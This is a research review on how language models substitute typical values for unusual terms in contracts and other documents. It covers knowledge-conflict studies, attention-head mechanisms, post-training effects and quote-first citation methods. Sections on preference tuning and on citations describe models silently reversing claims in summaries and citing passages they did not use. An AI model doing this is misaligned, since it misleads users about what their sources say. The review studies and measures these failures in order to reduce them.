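The best recent models follow a text that explicitly departs from the usual. Wu and Xiao tested this in November 2026 with 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0 percent. Without the redefinition, both chose the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time, so they followed the text despite a strong default. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the new meaning only 63.0 percent of the time, so the result doesn't hold for every current model.

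These prompts were short and the redefinition was obvious. Unusual contract terms are rarely so easy to spot, and they are often close in meaning to the usual ones. Roegiest, Chitta and colleagues (2023), in *A Search for Prompts*, noticed such a case while testing prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When asked what a party must do before assigning a contract (transferring it to someone else), the model often confused giving notice with obtaining consent, and it tended to favour consent.

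If consent is the usual requirement, this substitution is the one we would expect from the genre. Roegiest and colleagues attribute it to everyday English, where the difference between telling and asking matters less than in law. They give no count, so their observation only suggests that overrides happen. In Roegiest and Chitta's 2024 tests, the best scores on a similar question about assignment were 84 percent for both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, but the scores don't show which way the errors went.

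Another approach is to plant a departure and see whether models notice it. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant almost 24,000 flaws in contracts from the two collections, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. Some flaws removed a necessary term, and others made two sections contradict each other or made a clause conflict with the law. The researchers then asked four models whether a document contained any discrepancy.

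Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for more than 90 percent of the altered CUAD contracts. But its overall accuracy was only 47 to 50 percent, because it also answered yes for nearly all the unaltered ones. GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 32 to 36 percent. Some of the answers scored as false alarms may be correct, since real contracts contain inconsistencies and the scoring assumes the originals have none.

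The test is only loosely related to template override. An unusual term isn't a flaw, and a question about flaws leads a model to look for problems in a way that "How much can the licensee recover?" does not. A model could miss every planted flaw and still report each clause accurately when asked about it. The results do suggest that the models of 2025 can't be relied on to point out unprompted that something in a contract is odd or missing.

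### Statutes, glossaries and clinical notes

Outside contracts, the measurements come mainly from statutes and glossaries, and they are less informative about override.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 100 cases about real US tax law, with and without the relevant sections. Without examples in the prompt, it was right 71 percent of the time with the text and 38 percent without it. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the prompt included ten worked examples with reasoning, it scored 57 percent either way, so the text made no difference. But GPT-3 had probably seen these sections in training, since it could identify eight of the nine by number. The text and the model's memory therefore mostly agreed, so these results can't show whether it would favor its memory when the two conflict.

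Some of GPT-3's errors had a more ordinary cause. In one case, it correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but then applied the paragraph on parents instead of the next one, on step-parents, even though both were in the prompt.

Wu and Xiao also tested community glossaries from Reddit and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. With the source's definition in the prompt, accuracy was 93 percent on the glossaries and 94 percent on the documentation, leaving few errors that a template could explain. These figures are doubtful because when two other models checked 20 of the stored answers from each collection against the sources, they both supported only three of the Reddit answers and five of the exchange answers.

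None of the experiments in this section used company policies, privacy policies or radiology reports. The staff survey on AI scribes described earlier covers clinical notes, but it counts people who reported fabricated content, not errors per note.

One could measure the error by comparing each note with a recording of the consultation and counting the findings in the note that nobody mentioned. A scribe that fills in a template should add mostly normal findings, such as clear lungs or a regular heartbeat, because most notes contain them. A scribe that transcribes speech wrongly should also add abnormal findings, and its additions should resemble something in the recording. One could also remove the chest examination from a recording and check whether "lungs clear" still appears in the note.

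## How the network and its training favour the template

If a model has the liability clause in its prompt but still reports the usual cap, it has given too little weight to the clause or too much to the usual answer. Since 2024, researchers have traced both influences in open-weight models by switching off parts of a network and seeing how its answers change. They mostly tested small models on simple facts such as capital cities, so their results show how a template override could arise when a model reads a contract, but not that it does.

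### Copying and recall in one sum

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in a few dozen layers, one after another. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, its state, and every layer adds something to it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the step like this:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

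Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head divides a fixed amount of weight among the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's state. A head that puts almost all its weight on the word "three" in the liability clause can carry that word into the answer.

A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time and has no direct access to the clause. It adds information that training has linked to patterns in the token's internal state. If that state represents a liability cap in a software licence, the layer might add information that favours "one times the fees". Many researchers regard these layers as the main store of parametric knowledge.

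After the last layer, the model converts the state of the last token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities:

P(token) = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Suppose a user asks for the cap in the example licence as a multiple of the annual fees, and the model has written "The cap is". The next token is "three" if the model follows the licence and "one" if it follows the genre. The logits below are invented and cover only these two tokens.

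| Case | Copying adds to "three" | Stored associations add to "one" | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying outweighs the association | 4.0 | 2.5 | 82% |
| Weak copying | 1.5 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Strong association | 4.0 | 5.0 | 27% |

In the top row, "three" leads by 1.5, which gives odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. In the other two rows, the network gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence, although copying failed in one and worked normally in the other.

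Adding logits multiplies odds, so the sum looks like the formula for an ideal reader. In the top row, the association gives prior odds of about 12 to 1 against "three", and copying multiplies the odds in its favour by about 55. But a legible clause deserves a far larger factor than that, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it gets one. (A real network also can't be split so neatly, because later layers react to what earlier ones have added.)

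### Heads that copy from the prompt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that do the copying. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral families about it. A head got credit for a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head put its greatest attention weight on the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score was the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied this way.

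Only 3 to 6 percent of the heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a "retrieval head", and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. When the researchers switched off about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5 percent of the total, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. In one test, according to the hidden sentence, nothing in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. With some of its retrieval heads turned off, a model copied the sandwich but omitted the park. With all of them off, it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. This is very close to a template override, because when copying failed, the model gave the answer one would expect from any guide to the city.

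The effect was smaller on questions about recent news articles, which resemble ordinary document work more closely. Switching off retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered its score by 9.2 percent in one comparison and 23.1 percent in another. It hardly affected performance on questions the model could answer from its own knowledge.

Wu and colleagues also studied failures in unaltered models. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. When it took the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place. If a model took the wrong passage from a contract and that passage contained a usual value, the mistake would look like a genre error. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same kind of test as Wu and colleagues to detect retrieval heads.

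### Heads that recall, and heads that disagree

The hidden sentences did not contradict anything the models had learned. Jin and colleagues tested sentences that did, using GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 attention heads, and the larger GPT-J. They gave each model a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital of France. They used only countries whose capitals the model had learned.

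They then blocked the last token's access to particular words in the prompt. When the model had answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" made that answer more likely, as expected, but blocking "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely. Jin and colleagues conclude that early feed-forward layers add facts about the country to the word "France", and that later attention heads pick up "Paris" from there.

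So attention carries both the text and the stored knowledge, and a model can attend to the right clause but still extract the wrong thing from it. In a contract, the heading "Limitation of Liability" could supply the usual cap, just as "France" supplied "Paris", even with the correct number only a line below.

Jin and colleagues found that some of the later heads, which they call memory heads, mostly helped the model give the stored answer, while others, the context heads, mostly helped it give the answer in the text. To test the heads' role, they set the output of selected heads to zero in eight models. Removing heads that worked against the stored answer raised its use from 49.7 to 93.7 percent on average, and removing heads that worked against the text raised use of the text from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

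One of the eight, LLaMA 2 7B, behaved very differently when the false claim came in a short document instead of a single sentence. It then gave the answer in the text only 4.0 percent of the time, and 2.2 percent when instructed to follow the text. After the opposing heads were removed, it gave that answer 73.4 percent of the time. The information was therefore available to the network, but other heads had outweighed it.

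In a separate experiment, the prompt contained both a true sentence and a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the familiar answer 97.6 percent of the time, but it now copied that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. Similarly, if a user supplies a signed licence and the standard form it came from, the model could copy the usual cap from the form. Evidence of copying therefore does not prove that the model copied from the right document.

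### When copied information gets lost

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, moved from one-word answers to summaries and longer replies. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and responses in which people had marked claims that the accompanying text did not support. For each token, they computed how similar its meaning was to the parts of the text that an attention head was attending to, and how much each feed-forward layer changed the probabilities of the next token.

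Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average text score in truthful responses than in unfaithful ones. Late feed-forward layers changed the probabilities more in unfaithful responses. Because these are correlations, the researchers also added noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy and, in a separate run, amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers did.

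Attention heads sometimes missed the relevant text, but more often they attended to it and the model lost the information while writing. If that is also true of contracts, a display of the model's attention would not be good evidence that it had used the clause.

The scores don't measure whether an unsupported claim was typical of its genre, and a feed-forward layer can make a large change without adding a stored fact. A detector built from the scores was also far from perfect at identifying unfaithful responses. Across three Llama models, it achieved between 0.73 and 0.82 on this collection, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

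*ReDeEP* attributes much of the problem to late feed-forward layers, but in their work on capitals, Jin and colleagues found that removing such layers had little or no effect. Both results can be right, since amplifying a layer may do harm even if the model doesn't need that layer. The models and tasks also differed. Augenstein's group could remove most feed-forward neurons in the layers they studied with little change to the predictions, which is another reason to be cautious about claims of where models store knowledge.

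The studies agree more on timing. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) decoded the model's state after every layer to see which answer it favoured. Across model families, the stored answer and the answer in the text separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

### Why fixing single heads is unreliable

Even if some heads carry the genre and others carry the document, switching off the genre heads is a risky remedy. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed why in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, working with Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They found the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of a false capital given in a single sentence, then removed the same heads when a coherent paragraph supported the false capital.

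| Head removed (layer, head) | Change in probability of the text's answer, single sentence | The same, coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing two of the four memory heads made the model better at following a sentence but worse at following a paragraph, although the question and the false answer were the same. A head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so "memory head" describes only what a head does on one kind of prompt.

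Combining too many fixes can also make them less effective. Li and colleagues tried to restore the stored answer, which had a probability of only 0.03 against a coherent false paragraph. The best single intervention raised the probability to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it to only 0.14.

They had more success when they kept only heads that helped under every kind of conflict they tried, and ran the model twice so that one correction would not disturb the next. The tester still has to know which kinds of conflict to include. Someone who picked heads using one-line liability clauses might make the model worse at reading a cap spread over several paragraphs, and would have to test both kinds of clause. Customers of commercial models can't use this method because they have no access to the heads.

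### What repetition leaves behind

The stored association comes from training, and a simplified calculation shows why it ends up so strong. Suppose a share f of licences cap liability at one times the fees, and a model with no other clues gives "one" the probability p. After each example, training changes the weights so that the actual next token becomes more likely. An ordinary licence pushes the logit of "one" up in proportion to 1 − p, and an unusual licence pushes it down in proportion to p. The pushes balance when

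f × (1 − p) = (1 − f) × p

which is true only when p equals f. With Common Paper's 96 percent, the model would settle on odds of 24 to 1, a lead of about 3.2 for "one" over all other multiples together. Copying has to add more than that before the model is likelier to report an unusual cap than the usual one.

Most licences state the cap only once, which probably matters too. During training, the model reaches the number without having seen it earlier in the text, so it can only predict it from the genre and the other clauses. Training teaches it to copy details that a contract repeats, such as the parties' names. A user who supplies the licence and asks about the cap needs the model to copy a kind of number that training mostly taught it to guess.

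Experiments with artificial data show that networks can learn to rely less on the prompt when some classes are much more common than others in training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) describes small networks that could label an item either by recalling its class from training or by using examples in the prompt. When all 12,800 classes were equally common, the networks learned to use the prompt and stored almost nothing. When a few classes dominated heavily, the networks stored the common ones and stopped using the prompt. At a moderate skew, they did both. Large language models also do both, so the experiment explains why training can push them towards recall but doesn't predict what a model will do with a particular clause.

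Repetition in varied wording can also help a model use a fact as well as recall it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on one sentence could recall the fact but did not reliably apply it or combine it with others. Training on 24 varied prompts about the same fact cut the resulting gap in accuracy from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Lawyers word the twelve-month cap in many slightly different ways, which may be why a model can give it in answer to a question as well as when continuing a familiar sentence.

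Training can also teach a model which kinds of source to favour. *Formality is Favored* (2024) fine-tuned models on documents that contradicted each other. The models came to prefer the kind of source that agreed with the majority of the other documents. This preference was stronger when the majority was larger, and almost absent when the documents were evenly split. However, the experiment concerned conflicts within the training data, not conflicts between the training data and a document in the prompt, such as a negotiated licence.

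Models tend to resist a text more when it contradicts a fact about something frequently mentioned, but the effect is uneven. When Jeripity Venkata had models answer questions before they saw a contradiction, each unit increase in log-popularity reduced the odds of following the new text by 31 to 40 percent. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Larger models also relied more on memory, although this varied greatly between model families.

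If that explanation is right, the largest models may represent rare contract terms better than the frequency argument implies. Better representation would not remove the genre prior, however. A model can have learned that some licences have a cap of three times the fees and still assign a higher probability to the usual cap for this one.

### Fine-tuning and familiar wording

Developers turn a network trained on raw text into an assistant in several steps, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

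Models can keep their ability to copy through these steps. Wu and colleagues found that chat models used largely the same retrieval heads as the base models they came from, with the heads' scores in the two versions correlating above 0.8. But post-training can change how much the copied information affects the answer.

Fine-tuning data may do little to train a model to use a document. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that only a small share of the examples in three common datasets depended on text the user had supplied. It argues that models trained on such data learn to give the user's text less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises a related result by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning strengthens a model's reliance on stored knowledge when many training examples have answers the model already knows.

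Contract data could easily fail to reward a model for reading the document. If a developer trains a model on questions about liability caps, the model can answer most of them correctly by guessing the usual cap. It needs to find the clause only for the few contracts with unusual caps.

But post-training makes some models rely more on memorised answers and others less. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on the same conflicts between document and memory. In the Qwen3 family, post-training lowered the use of memorised answers by 12.7 points on average. In Ministral-3, the version tuned for instructions used them 20.9 points more than the base model, and the version tuned for reasoning used them 5.0 points less. Changing the phrasing of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 points or more, so these figures also depend on how the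 test is worded.

Researchers particularly suspect preference tuning because people may like familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that human preference data favour such text, a tendency they named typicality bias. It also cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges give higher ratings than people do to text the models can easily predict. If such judges supply the preferences, a model could learn that the standard phrase is the better answer.

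Nik Khah and Bahreini's own experiment supports only part of this account. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training and had every version write short stories and judge pairs of them. The stories became more predictable. Scored by a model from the other family, they were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25 percent less in the other. Nearly all of that change came with supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. When the models judged pairs, their preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point, and the data rule out growth of more than about five points.

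A model can report an unusual value, such as a cap of three times the fees, in predictable legal prose. The risk comes from phrases that make the usual value likely to come next, such as "the fees paid in the previous". Nobody seems to have measured whether preference tuning makes such phrases more common in answers about contracts.

### Sources that contradict the model's beliefs

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that post-training can make a model misreport a document, but it concerns documents of a special kind. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short research reports. The reports in each pair differed only in their central claim, which the model would accept in one version and which conflicted with its beliefs in the other. Each report presented its claim as the finding of a large study at several institutions, so that nothing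 in the style would make it seem doubtful.

The models had to summarise each report in one sentence. The researchers did not ask whether the claim was true. If a report concluded that 2 + 2 = 5, a summary with "2 + 2 = 4" was unfaithful. A summary that gave the claim as written and added a separate warning counted as faithful. The main measure was

faithfulness gap = % faithful when the claim agrees with the model − % faithful when it conflicts

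All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. For four of the models, the developers had also published versions from different stages of post-training, and in all four models the gap grew sharply with preference tuning.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
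| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |

On health, science and social claims that safety training targets, Tulu-3 70B summarised 90.9 percent of the conflicting reports faithfully before preference tuning and 36.3 percent after it. Summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. As with substitutions in a contract, the reader gets a fluent sentence with the expected content and no sign that the source differs.

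Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points, but more than half of its unfaithful responses to conflicting reports were refusals, which are easy to tell apart from summaries. The style of the source also mattered. On 328 real social media posts with health misinformation, models almost never reversed a claim but usually weakened it, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims".

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference data penalise a model much more for repeating a harmful claim than for summarising badly. To test the role of safety data, they trained their own 8-billion-parameter model with and without it. Removing the data improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after preference tuning. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because other factual topics got slightly worse. Safety training therefore explains some of the gap on safety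 topics and very little of the rest.

They also scored faithful and unfaithful summaries with the reward model for Tulu 3, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. It gave the faithful summary the higher score in 97.4 percent of pairs on subjective topics but only 78.6 percent on safety topics. The training signal therefore still rewarded faithfulness, but less on the topics where the models failed most. A second way of pairing the summaries gave a different result. The researchers do not blame the tuning method itself, because another method might learn the same thing from the same data. When they rebuilt the preference pairs to reward faithful summaries, the gap roughly halved.

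How far this applies to contracts depends on what a model believes about an unusual term. The average gap across the models was 30.7 points for safety topics, 16.8 for false facts and mathematics, and −0.4 for historical, political and open scientific questions, on which the models had no firm belief.

A liability cap of three times the fees is neither false nor unsafe, and a model has only an expectation about it, not a firm belief. The near-zero result on neutral topics is therefore a reason to doubt that preference tuning makes models misreport ordinary contract terms. No one has shown that it does. A clause that a model takes to be unlawful or dangerous, such as one excluding liability for deaths caused by negligence, would be more like the claims in the experiment.

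## Making the model quote the document before it answers

Customers of a commercial model can't alter the network or its training, but they can change what the model writes before it answers. In *citation-forced grounding*, the model has to quote passages from the source document and base each claim on them. Most published versions leave out at least one of the steps below.

### Five steps on one licence

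Suppose the example licence has the clause "The licensor's liability may not exceed three times the annual fees", and the licensee asks how much it can recover if the software fails.

1. The model lists every passage that might bear on the question, here the clauses on liability, insurance and fees.
2. It copies each passage word for word.
3. An ordinary program searches the licence for each copy as a string of characters and rejects any copy it can't find.
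4. The model receives the question and the surviving copies in a new prompt, without the rest of the licence, and answers.
5. A second model or a person checks that each claim in the answer follows from its passage.

Suppose in the second step the model writes "The licensor's liability may not exceed one times the annual fees". The sentence reads well and matches the usual cap, so a reviewer would probably accept it. But the program doesn't find those characters in the licence, so it rejects the copy, and the substitution is caught before the model answers.

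A strict match rule also rejects harmless differences, such as a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, therefore accept copies that differ only in case, minor symbols or formatting, and copies with an ellipsis in the middle. (This is a different team from the one that tested models on non-disclosure agreements.) The ellipsis is dangerous for contracts because it can omit words that change a clause's meaning. "The licensor's liability may not exceed … the annual fees" contains only words from the clause, but it gives the usual cap instead of the one in the contract.

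Another option is to repair the quotation. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that collects evidence of which healthcare organisations use which software. If at least 75 percent of a quotation's characters match the page, but not in one unbroken run, the system substitutes the page's text. That would turn "one times" back into "three times". It would also hide the model's error, so a tester should record every repair.

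### Why the order matters

A model generates each token from the text so far, so the order of quotation and answer determines what each can depend on. If the quotation comes first, the calculation is

P(quotation | licence, question) × P(answer | quotation, licence, question)

and if the answer comes first, it is

P(answer | licence, question) × P(quotation | answer, licence, question)

The two products would be equal for a perfectly consistent reasoner, but a language model isn't one. In the second version, it produces the answer exactly as if it didn't have to quote anything. In the first version, the words "three times the annual fees" come just before the answer, where the model can easily copy them. They serve much the same purpose as a verbatim trace in human memory. The fourth step also removes the licence from the calculation, including the dozens of ordinary clauses that suggest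 an ordinary cap.

In *Task Matters*, models copied a sentence well even when it contradicted what they had learned, but did worse when they had to answer from it. An override could therefore still happen in the fourth step, after a perfect copy. The question also still shows that the document is a software licence, so the genre prior remains.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that wrote its answer first and then supported it with a quotation from a web page or a document the user supplied. While the 280-billion-parameter model was quoting, software could restrict it to tokens that continued an exact passage from the source. Without that restriction, an early version's quotations were verbatim about 75 percent of the time. Human raters found 80 percent of the finished system's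 answers to factual search questions both plausible and supported, compared with 67 percent for questions that asked for an explanation.

Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflected the model's reason for its answer. Forcing exact quotation after the answer also has a drawback for contracts. A model that has already answered "one year's fees" must quote real text, perhaps the clause that sets the annual fee, so it can't produce the altered quotation that would have exposed the override.

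### Better citations, about the same accuracy

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that made it possible to measure citations automatically. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is lower when an answer cites passages that add no support. A separate model judges support. A third measure, correctness, is based on how many of the known answers appear in the response. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counts nine studies that reused ALCE.

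They tested a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023 on ambiguous questions that Wikipedia can answer:

| Procedure | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with citations, from five passages | 40.4% | 73.6% |
| The same, keeping the best-cited of four answers | 40.2% | 84.8% |
| Answer with citations, from extracts of ten passages | 41.4% | 65.3% |
| Answer without any passages, citations added afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% |

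Choosing the best-cited answer improved the citations by 11 points but didn't improve correctness. Answering from extracts, which is closest to the fourth step above, raised correctness by one point, but the model also had twice as many passages to draw on.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested quoting first more directly in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. They trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on the same questions. The first answered with citations straight away, and the second copied supporting quotations before answering. The third also quoted first, but had further training that favoured answers consistent with the quotations.

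| Training | Correctness, Wikipedia questions | Citation score, Wikipedia questions | Correctness, explanations | Citation score, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.3 | 65.6 | 9.6 | 41.2 |
| Quote first | 39.0 | 67.4 | 10.0 | 46.2 |
| Quote first, trained for consistency | 40.8 | 73.6 | 9.2 | 56.9 |

Quoting first improved the citation score, which combines recall and precision, but more of the gain came from training the model to stick to what it had quoted. Correctness barely changed. Raters found that between 6 and 14 percent of the trained model's quotations were not genuine or came from a different document than the one it named, so a string match between each quotation and the named document would have been useful.

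These results don't settle whether quoting first would prevent overrides. The GPT-3.5 model did almost as well on the Wikipedia questions without any passages, so what it had learned in training must often have agreed with the text, and in those cases there was no override to prevent. A fair test would compare the two orders on atypical contract terms, and nobody seems to have published one.

Citations added after the answer is written can still be good. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared several methods of each kind on four datasets. Citing afterwards covered more of the claims with competitive accuracy, while citing during generation was more precise but slower. The quality of the search for passages mattered most in both. However, a passage found afterwards can support a claim without having influenced it.

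### Exact quotations that support too little

Language models in 2026 can usually copy text exactly. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 of them 222 questions about four US clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model saw the same guideline sections and had to follow every claim with a quotation from them. A program checked whether the quotations were exact, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they supported every point of the claim.

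| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | The same after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

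Most of the failures were claims that included a detail missing from the quotation. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation, but the passage it quoted gave only the dose and the purpose. A detail the model added because documents of that genre usually include it would look the same.

In the second search, DeepSeek V4 Flash looked for the missing evidence in the sections that the answering model had read. It found evidence for about nine in ten of Claude Opus 5's additions, which suggests that Claude had mostly quoted too little rather than invented details. This isn't conclusive, because these guidelines are public, and a detail that is in the text could also have come from the model's training data. A private contract would be a better test.

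Exact copying also depends on the material. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models that draft education plans from interview transcripts. Only 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations from parents matched the transcript, compared with 97.4 percent of its quotations from the clinical guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0 percent on the transcripts. The test used only ten transcripts, but a developer still can't assume that a model will copy other documents as exactly as it copies guidelines.

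The fifth step, checking that a claim follows from its passage, is also harder than it looks. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited page of a legal document supported a claim. The models tended to accept pages that were only on the same topic, and sometimes wrote that a page "expressly states" something it didn't contain. Prompting them to look for the specific support raised recall on the hard cases by 6.5 to 35.5 points, depending on the model and the collection.

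One way to avoid the problem is to leave out the answer. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a search system for research papers that returns only exact passages. Such a system can't replace "three times" with "one times", but it can still choose the wrong passage or cut off an exception. On 100 pairs of a question and a text, a small specialised model scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the words that people had highlighted, and the best large language model scored 48.7. (People can reasonably disagree about what to highlight, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.)

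### Citations to passages the model did not use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite any passage that agrees. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) draws the same distinction for contract questions, where a model's stated reasoning can entail its answer even if the answer doesn't depend on the clause cited in that reasoning.

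Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations by Command R+, a model built to cite its sources, and found that a few matching words were often enough for it to cite a document. They took a few words from one of the model's answers, added them to another document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when it was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited.

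Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else, and counted any citation of those passages, the rate was 79 to 90 percent. Without the planted words it was 100 percent, so the high rate was not evidence that the words attracted citations. When they planted words in relevant but uncited passages, the words attracted the citation for 9 to 15 percent of claims on the Wikipedia-based questions and 3 percent on web questions. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers were no better.

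Planting words in the documents tests only where the model puts its citation. The answer itself may still come from the documents. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the answer as the knowledge-conflict experiments did, by changing a fact, usually a date, throughout the passages. Six open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters still gave the value learned in training in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the classifiable cases. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the largest did this most often. The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of these answers.

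The usual automatic check, a model trained to detect whether one text entails another, did no better than chance at telling remembered answers from those based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That doesn't fully explain their data, since they had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for a remembered answer contained the value in the answer. The checking model probably responded to the shared topic rather than the date.

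A plain string search would have done better. The value in the answer appeared in 96.5 percent of the passages cited for answers that came from the text, and in none of the passages cited for answers that didn't. For the example licence, a program can check whether the multiple in the answer also appears in the quotation. It would reject an answer of "one times" if the quotation said "three times". The check works only for values that the model repeats as written, not for paraphrased conditions.

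### Relevant documents and poorly supported answers

Frontier models showed a similar gap in a 2026 competition on scientific questions, where each question came with ten documents, some irrelevant. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, entered answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 cited only documents that were on the organisers' list of relevant ones, and 90 percent of the documents GPT-5.5 cited were on that list.

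They then scored the answers with a method called RAGAs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits an answer into separate claims and decides whether the documents support each one:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

| System | Score against all ten documents | Score against cited documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with selected excerpts | 0.74 | 0.74 |
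| The same, with extra filtering of excerpts and citations | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The scores don't establish Michaels and Johnson's conclusion that the frontier models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. A claim the judge marked unsupported may come from memory, but the model may also have inferred it from several documents, or the judge may have overlooked its support. The comparison is also uneven, because the frontier models read full documents while Gemma received excerpts. Michaels and Johnson acknowledge using a single judge whose reliability they had not measured. The test had only 47 questions, and the extra filtering made no statistically significant difference to the citation score. Changing facts in the documents, as Abbas and colleagues did, would show more directly where the answers came from.

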